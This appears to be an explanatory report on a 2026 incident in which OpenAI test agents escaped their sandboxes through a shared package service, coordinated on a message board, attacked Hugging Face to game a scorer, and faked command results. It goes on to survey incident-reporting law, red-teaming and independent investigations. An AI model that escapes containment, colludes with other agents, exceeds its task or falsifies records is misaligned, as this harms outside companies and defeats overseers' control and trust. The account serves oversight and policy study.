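OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do.

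The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text called a *flag*. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for other ways to pass.

They found one in a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The service had internet access, and every sandbox could connect to it. Agents learned to make it forward their requests to outside websites. They also used it to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

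METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents did next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

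The attack began on 10 July, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined these with unknown vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's software, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

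### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and so expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how to get past this check.

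OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task but joined anyway, often because it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. At least one agent refused, and a reader comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong, asks for its name so that people can honour it.

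### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents' activity had set off alarms well before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | One team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Monitoring software detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
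| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy use crashed the package service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
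| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual use of credentials | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI.

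OpenAI's main failure was in how it acted on what its monitoring found. The alert on 27 June led responders to the right test and to the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crashed service did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. An attack by outsiders would probably have prompted a stronger reaction, but this suspicious activity came from a hacking test, where scanning a network can look like part of the test.

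The repair in early July closed particular routes but did not remove the cause. OpenAI blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator control, withdrew the shared password and wiped the message board by rebuilding the service. But it still gave agents the same impossible tasks and a package service that could reach the internet. The agents got out again within about a day of the restart.

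After 19 July, OpenAI went much further. It stopped the test, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By then, the agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model. It now decides separately for each kind of work whether a model may run again and under which restrictions.

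OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the staff on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless research, and staff may resent it if false alarms are common.

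According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had made the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Finding a known attack in old records is easier than noticing an unfamiliar one as it happens.

### Isolating a test from everything else

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they were not isolated. To judge whether a sandbox is isolated, a developer has to trace every service it can reach, every system those services can reach, and so on. One shared service with internet access can connect every sandbox to the outside world.

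Large numbers of agents make such gaps more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1200, or about 99.8%. About six will get out if the agents cannot communicate, but all 1,200 can escape if the first to succeed can tell the rest how.

OpenAI has since adopted defence in depth. Sandboxes for high-risk tests now have two separate layers of network control, and the company no longer allows them even an indirect route to the internet. It also plans to have its own models attack the research network regularly to find gaps.

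The filters OpenAI uses in its products might have prevented the attack. In early experiments after the incident, running the models with the instructions and software from its products could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A developer cannot fully measure hacking ability with such restrictions in place, but it can have the reviewing model stop the run if it detects an action against anything outside the test. This would barely affect the measurement.

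OpenAI says its products' safeguards were not at fault, because the agents ran without them. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, but it also means that the least restricted agents were running inside the company, where no customer could notice and report problems.

### Who investigates

OpenAI invited METR to investigate in late July. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

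The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

The agents could also tamper with the evidence. In at least 96 of the records, an agent had faked the result of a command, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer. The fakes METR found were small and obvious. Subtler ones would have been harder to notice, so investigators of similar incidents will need logs stored where agents cannot reach them.

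OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. METR could not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to its conclusions are noted in the text.

METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why. But it cannot be used to determine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or whether the repairs will work, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's statements about both.

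The LessWrong commenter calls the terms "extremely restrictive" and wants access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. An airline cannot choose which days of a crash investigation the NTSB may examine. Failing that, the commenter proposes that lawmakers make such investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity.

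METR has a reason to be more accommodating because it depends on companies' cooperation. It acknowledges having worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its findings. This concern is an argument for compulsory investigations, since an investigator with a legal right of access doesn't need another invitation.

METR has also asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

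### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state claims that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

The state relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other covers *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

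According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

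California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, the total would be only about $270,000, but a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which is probably more important.

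OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. METR's findings support the claim that other companies have had similar incidents. They don't show whether OpenAI ignored warnings, a charge the court has yet to decide.

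### Why nobody knows how many incidents there are

Two public collections record AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about harm from AI. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually with a link to a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one.

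Both are useful for finding examples. A company about to launch a refund agent can look up what went wrong with similar ones. But their totals depend on news coverage as well as harm. Suppose 200 serious incidents happen every year, and journalists report 10% of them one year and 20% the next. The count doubles from 20 to 40 even though the number of serious incidents hasn't changed.

Some harms also get more news coverage than others. Reporters will write about a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but they are unlikely to hear of an agent that underpaid thousands of refunds by $5 each. If California's figures are right, more than 50 of OpenAI's incidents could not have appeared in any public database, because nobody outside the company had heard of them.

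Deciding what counts as one incident is another problem. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, 700 (one per agent) or several (one per organisation whose systems the agents used). A total means little without a rule for counting incidents, and even with one, readers can't judge risk from the total unless they know how much people used the systems.

Security teams also learn from incidents by sharing details in confidence. Banking, electric power and other industries run *information sharing and analysis centres*, where members warn each other about current attacks. A warning might contain the internet addresses an attacker is using or a list of stolen passwords, and members can act on it within hours. Because the warning stays private, a company can share embarrassing details without alerting the attacker or the press.

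Sharing evidence directly also helped OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI sent Hugging Face credentials that it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and it had also seen one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Neither company could have connected its findings to the other's as quickly from news stories.

Confidential sharing does little for anyone outside the group. Customers cannot use the information to choose a safer product, researchers cannot study it, and voters cannot judge whether the law is adequate. Reports to a government can partly solve this problem, because an official who receives reports from every company can publish totals without naming anyone.

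### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable models and for providers of systems in sensitive uses.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must run tests on these models, including adversarial ones, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

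"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice sets time limits. A developer that signs the code promises a first report within:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

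OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were involved in the break-in, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The limit may not have applied, because the Act covers models on the European market and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as people use it. Under Article 73, it must report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

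These two duties have little practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk even then.

### What American states require

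California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

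The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

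California found that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the definition. The fourth kind comes closest, since agents got around OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify records. But the deception was mostly aimed at an automatic scorer, and the state would have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

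Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted an earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, the company asked the state to expand the law's safeguards.

SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the law's aim as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the government ways to check their claims. The report recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

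New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The main difference is that large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that cross the reporting threshold, so it might have made no difference to the Hugging Face case. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

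The table compares the reporting duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | In effect | Who must report | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
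| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, so the European fine could be hundreds of times larger than either American one. The American penalties may matter more for the publicity and investigations that come with them than for the money.

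### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

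These deadlines concern how companies organise their safety work, and none sets a time limit for reporting an incident. Breaking the accord also carries no statutory fine, although a company that misleads the public about whether it keeps its promises could face a lawsuit like California's. The accord's value will depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests settling this before an incident, when the company has less reason to narrow the questions. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may have to define the audit without those standards.

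## Where does the comparison with computer security break down?

Computer security is a good guide to AI when someone attacks a system to steal money or data. It helps less when people disagree about how the system should behave, when nobody is attacking it, when the system itself pursues a goal its developer does not want, or when the harm is permanent or falls on outsiders. The methods of drug regulators and air-crash investigators fit some of these cases better. But those methods rely on investigators who can publish bad news, and outside testers of AI systems often work under limits set by the developer.

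### Merge or separate?

Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a specialised form of red-teaming in computer security. They point out that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and they argue that merging the two would save effort. Security already has standard agreements for testers, bodies that coordinate disclosure, and well-maintained tools, and extending these to AI should be quicker and cheaper than building new ones. Security teams have also adapted to major new technologies before, including the internet and cloud computing.

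Critics think AI is too different for methods from computer security to work. Sinha and colleagues disagree, but they describe two properties of AI models that support the critics' view: the models fail in ways nobody predicted, and engineers often can't explain a failure even after finding it.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI differs in kind from ordinary software, its vulnerabilities do not. They add that security testers sometimes work on closed or badly documented software whose code they can't read. This answers the problem of unexplained failures well, since testers can attack a system without understanding it. Unpredictable failures are harder to address this way. A tester of ordinary software can work through a list of common mistakes, but Sinha and colleagues concede that it is often unclear how to look for AI failures that appear only in rare situations.

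Existing security channels often have no place for AI reports, which supporters of separate institutions can also cite in their favour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI security, and 36% gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. The study found that 39% either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel, and most of these probably have no channel. Researchers could not report an ordinary software bug to those companies either. The companies seem to neglect reports in general, and a separate AI centre would not make them answer.

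The two sides are closer in practice than in principle. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect the existing reporting networks instead of competing with them. Security professionals who advised on it wanted the form to work with CVE and CWE, while academic researchers wanted severity ratings to distinguish harm to one person from harm to society, and one form can do both. The institutions can also merge while the skills remain separate. CSET points out that attacking a model with prompts and attacking the software around it require different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other.

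### The organisation around the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that security teams and AI teams have both reduced red-teaming to breaking things. They think red teams should question every decision that could lead to a failure, including the decision to build the system. One of their examples is an Israeli intelligence unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Israel created it after the 1973 Yom Kippur War because analysts had wrongly agreed before the war that Arab troop movements posed no threat.

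They divide red-teaming into two levels. *Micro-level* red-teaming tests the model for unexpected abilities, limits and risks. *Macro-level* red-teaming examines the whole system through seven stages of its life cycle. For each stage, the table gives a question the airline's red team could ask.

| Stage | Question for the airline |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the airline need an AI agent to issue refunds at all? |
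| Design | Can customers reach a person who can overrule the agent? |
| Data | Do the past refund decisions in the training data treat some customers unfairly? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with outside software that the agent relies on? |
| Deployment | Can the airline return to its old process if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Do staff receive so many false alerts that they ignore real ones? |
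| Retirement | What happens to stored conversations when the airline replaces the agent? |

Findings should pass between the levels. If the model testers find that the agent readily accepts forged certificates, the airline should reconsider letting it approve waivers. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend *meta-level* red-teaming, which looks for failures that arise only when systems and people interact. For example, the airline's agent and a hotel's agent could each pass a test on its own but fail when both try to help a customer stranded by a storm. Each changes its booking to match the other's, and they keep changing dates all night.

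A framework this broad covers most of risk management. A team that has to question the business plan, the data and the contracts may have little time left to look for attacks. A company's claim to have "red-teamed" its product would also become even vaguer. The best argument for the framework is the kind of failure that led to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Good metrics outweighed testers' doubts, and attacking the model harder would not have fixed that decision process.

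Majumdar and colleagues partly agree with both sides of the debate about merging. They want AI teams to draw on security's long experience of testing and reporting, but they also support disclosure centres for AI. Organisations could subscribe to reports by tag, so a company using Llama 3.3 would receive every report about that model. They acknowledge that security practices may not transfer well, because AI systems behave partly at random and their effects depend on the people around them.

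### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

Ordinary software often comes with a specification. If the specification says an airline's refund tool must pay only the person who made the booking, paying anyone else is a bug. But suppose a customer asks the airline's AI agent whether a rival has a cheaper flight. The customer wants an honest answer, while the airline may want the agent to change the subject. A tester can record what the agent does, but whether it is a flaw depends on how much weight the agent should give to the customer's wishes and the airline's.

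AI has no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers of the 2024 red-teaming event at DEF CON had to choose one. According to CSET, they counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the *model card*, a document describing how the model and its guardrails should behave. Participants also had to show statistically that their input was likely to produce the bad output, so a single success was not enough. Even with these rules, judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand, and CSET found that deciding what counts as harm often remained subjective.

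Computer security has a similar but smaller difficulty. Its definition of a vulnerability includes violations of unwritten policies, and Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw in much the same way. Companies and researchers also argue about whether a behaviour in ordinary software is a bug or a feature.

A company can settle many disputes in advance by publishing rules specific enough to test. For example, an airline could tell its AI agent to "give the lowest fare you can find, including rivals' fares". Testers then know more clearly what to check, but the rule itself can still be bad. If the airline instead forbade its agent to mention rivals, an agent that followed this rule perfectly would pass every test while serving customers worse.

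### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the airline's agent gives wrong answers about compensation to 2% of customers who write in English and 8% of those who write in Polish. Nobody planned this or uses deception to profit from it. A threat model starts with what an attacker wants, so it would probably leave this problem out, as it would have left out GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Security teams also have experience with accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. There was no attacker, but security teams would have recognized the response from dealing with attacks: withdraw the update, restore the computers, and release future updates in stages. Logs, rollbacks and incident response work much the same way whatever caused the failure.

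Security's way of deciding what to fix first transfers less well. Security red teams prioritize weaknesses that attackers are likely to exploit. In the earlier example, the forged medical certificate worked 60 times a month and cost the airline $100 each time, or $6,000 a month. If 5,000 customers a month ask about compensation in Polish, and 400 of them lose $250 each because they get a wrong answer, customers lose $100,000 a month. A team that ranked problems by how likely attackers were to exploit them would fix the certificate problem first, even though the wrong answers cause the larger loss.

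Some harms that involve no attacker also develop too slowly to appear in a short test. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider both immediate effects, such as a biased answer, and later ones, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the work people do. To find the later effects, testers would have to study how different groups use a system over time, which is closer to social research than to breaking into a network.

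### The system as an insider

Security teams usually think of software as something to protect, but if an agent pursues a goal that its developer does not want, the software itself is the adversary. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the closest model in security is *insider threat*, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it.

In 2025, they judged that such systems posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial situations. That judgement is now out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company. Two months later, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

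Many controls on employees also work on agents. An employer can limit each person's access, require a colleague's approval for large payments, keep logs that staff cannot alter, and withdraw access at the first sign of trouble. The employer can do all of this without knowing who is dishonest. In the same way, the airline can let its agent propose a refund but not approve one.

The comparison with computer security is weaker for safeguards that rely on people being different from one another. When two employees must approve a payment, a thief needs an accomplice. Two copies of one model may both miss the same bad payment, so a person or a different model should do the second check. Employers also deter theft with the threat of dismissal and prosecution, but there is little reason to expect either to deter an AI agent.

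Developers have some advantages over employers, though. They can put an agent in the same situation a thousand times, and they can read its written reasoning. The second advantage may not last. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warns that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. It asks developers not to adopt any design that makes this worse while safety depends on monitoring. Repeated tests also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

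### Harm to people outside the company

A security red team mainly looks for harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. An AI system can harm other people while its owner loses nothing. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's eating disorder, for example, may look like a success to its developer, because the teenager keeps coming back.

Security takes some account of outsiders. When thieves steal records from a hospital, the patients suffer most, and the law can make the hospital notify and compensate them. The harm to patients then costs the hospital money, which gives it a reason to pay for better protection. Air Canada's loss in the chatbot case had a similar effect. But this works only if the victims notice the harm, can show what caused it, and have the means to complain, and the teenager may never connect the illness with the chatbot.

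Red teams therefore need people who understand these harms. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists about AI systems helping users with weapons. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most employees who red-team AI know little about languages, cultures, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. A specialist in network intrusion may not be able to judge whether a reply in Portuguese to a suicidal user is safe.

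The work can also harm the testers. To find out whether a chatbot will produce violent or sexual abuse, someone has to ask for it and read the answers. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to that faced by content moderators, and Majumdar and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity. Computer security has some relevant experience, since police computer specialists examine similar material, but few people who test corporate networks need support for this kind of harm. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to limit testers' exposure and provide services to help them recover. A company could also let testers refuse a subject, move them between subjects, and use software to sort the replies so that people read only those that need human judgement.

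### Harm that nobody can undo

Security teams expect some attacks to succeed, so they plan to detect them quickly and recover. This approach suits refund fraud against an airline. If criminals make 10,000 attempts to get a $100 refund and the airline's guardrails stop 99.9% of them, ten succeed and the airline loses $1,000.

Now suppose the 10,000 attempts are requests for help making a virus that could kill millions of people. Ten successes would be far too many, and detecting them the next day might not help. If the attempts are independent, the guardrails could fail only about once in 195,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. The guardrails that were good enough for refunds fail nearly 200 times as often.

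Security does deal with permanent losses. No one can make a published secret confidential again, so governments keep some networks disconnected from the internet. The United States also forbids anyone from handling a nuclear weapon alone. In these cases, governments rely on prevention much more than on recovery. A dangerous answer from a chatbot is also only one step towards a catastrophe, because the user still needs skill, equipment and materials. Other barriers, such as checks on people who order DNA, can stop an attack.

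Defence in depth therefore still applies, but for harms that nobody can undo, developers have to put more effort into what happens before release, including deciding whether to release a model at all. That decision matters most for open-weight models, because no one can recall them.

### What drug safety offers

Drug regulators also assume that tests before release will miss some harms, since a trial may include only a few thousand patients. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, many countries began collecting reports of suspected side effects, as Britain did through its Yellow Card scheme from 1964. Doctors and patients can send in a report without proving that the drug was responsible or that anyone did anything wrong, so the method suits harms that have no attacker.

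Regulators then look for effects that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which is the share of reports about that drug that mention the effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs. The same calculation would work for AI. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about one assistant, and 60 of them (3%) describe someone who stopped taking prescribed medicine on its advice. For all other assistants, the figure is 200 out of 40,000 reports (0.5%). The ratio is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. Under one widely used rule, regulators look more closely if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is not due to chance.

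This method doesn't require the number of users, which AI incident databases usually lack. But a high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because a news story about the assistant could prompt people to send reports they would not otherwise have sent.

Reports also work badly when a product makes a common problem slightly more common. Some of the tens of millions of people who took the painkiller Vioxx had heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, so an individual doctor could not tell which ones the drug had caused. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators would face the same difficulty with an AI assistant that made its users slightly more anxious.

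A drug also stays the same for years, while a developer may change a model or its system prompt every week. A useful report would have to record which version the person used, and most users don't know.

### What aviation offers

Under international rules, an air accident investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. The law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. People who made mistakes therefore have less to lose by describing them. By contrast, anything OpenAI's staff write about the Hugging Face break-in could become evidence in California's lawsuit.

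The aviation industry also learns from events that nearly became accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The US aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for accidental violations they report within ten days, and NASA removes names from the reports before publishing them. With a similar system for AI, an engineer who saw agents escape from a test could report the escape outside the company before the agents attacked anyone. Such reports are especially valuable when the harm would be irreversible, because a near miss may be the only chance to learn.

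AI regulators could not copy everything from aviation. An AI failure, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed for months. Authorities also cannot take every copy of an open-weight model out of use the way they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people.

Aviation investigators can usually publish the cause of an accident without worrying that it will help someone repeat the harm. A detailed account of a working jailbreak can help developers fix the weakness, but it also gives criminals instructions. AI investigators would therefore still need to follow computer security's practice of withholding some details until someone has fixed the weakness.

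### Who pays the testers?

An investigation is less credible if its subject controls it. In Stanford HAI's workshop report *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticises the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts", alongside the companies' own assessments.

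Outside testers also need funding. If the developer pays them directly, they may lose the next contract after an unwelcome report. Charitable donations avoid this conflict of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls them unpredictable and too small. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start.

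Drug regulation has a similar arrangement. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the US regulator's review of new medicines, but the companies cannot choose their reviewers or withhold payment after a bad result. A common fund for AI would need the same protection, which a fund run by the developers' own association might not provide. Public rules could help, and in its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked experts what independence and qualifications the EU should require of outside evaluators.

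### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who can speak to them. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Within about three weeks, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, on which Balesni also worked.

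OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details.

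The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says he was told, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior staff supported the work.

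Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access but it didn't, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about harder-to-monitor models to a news site.

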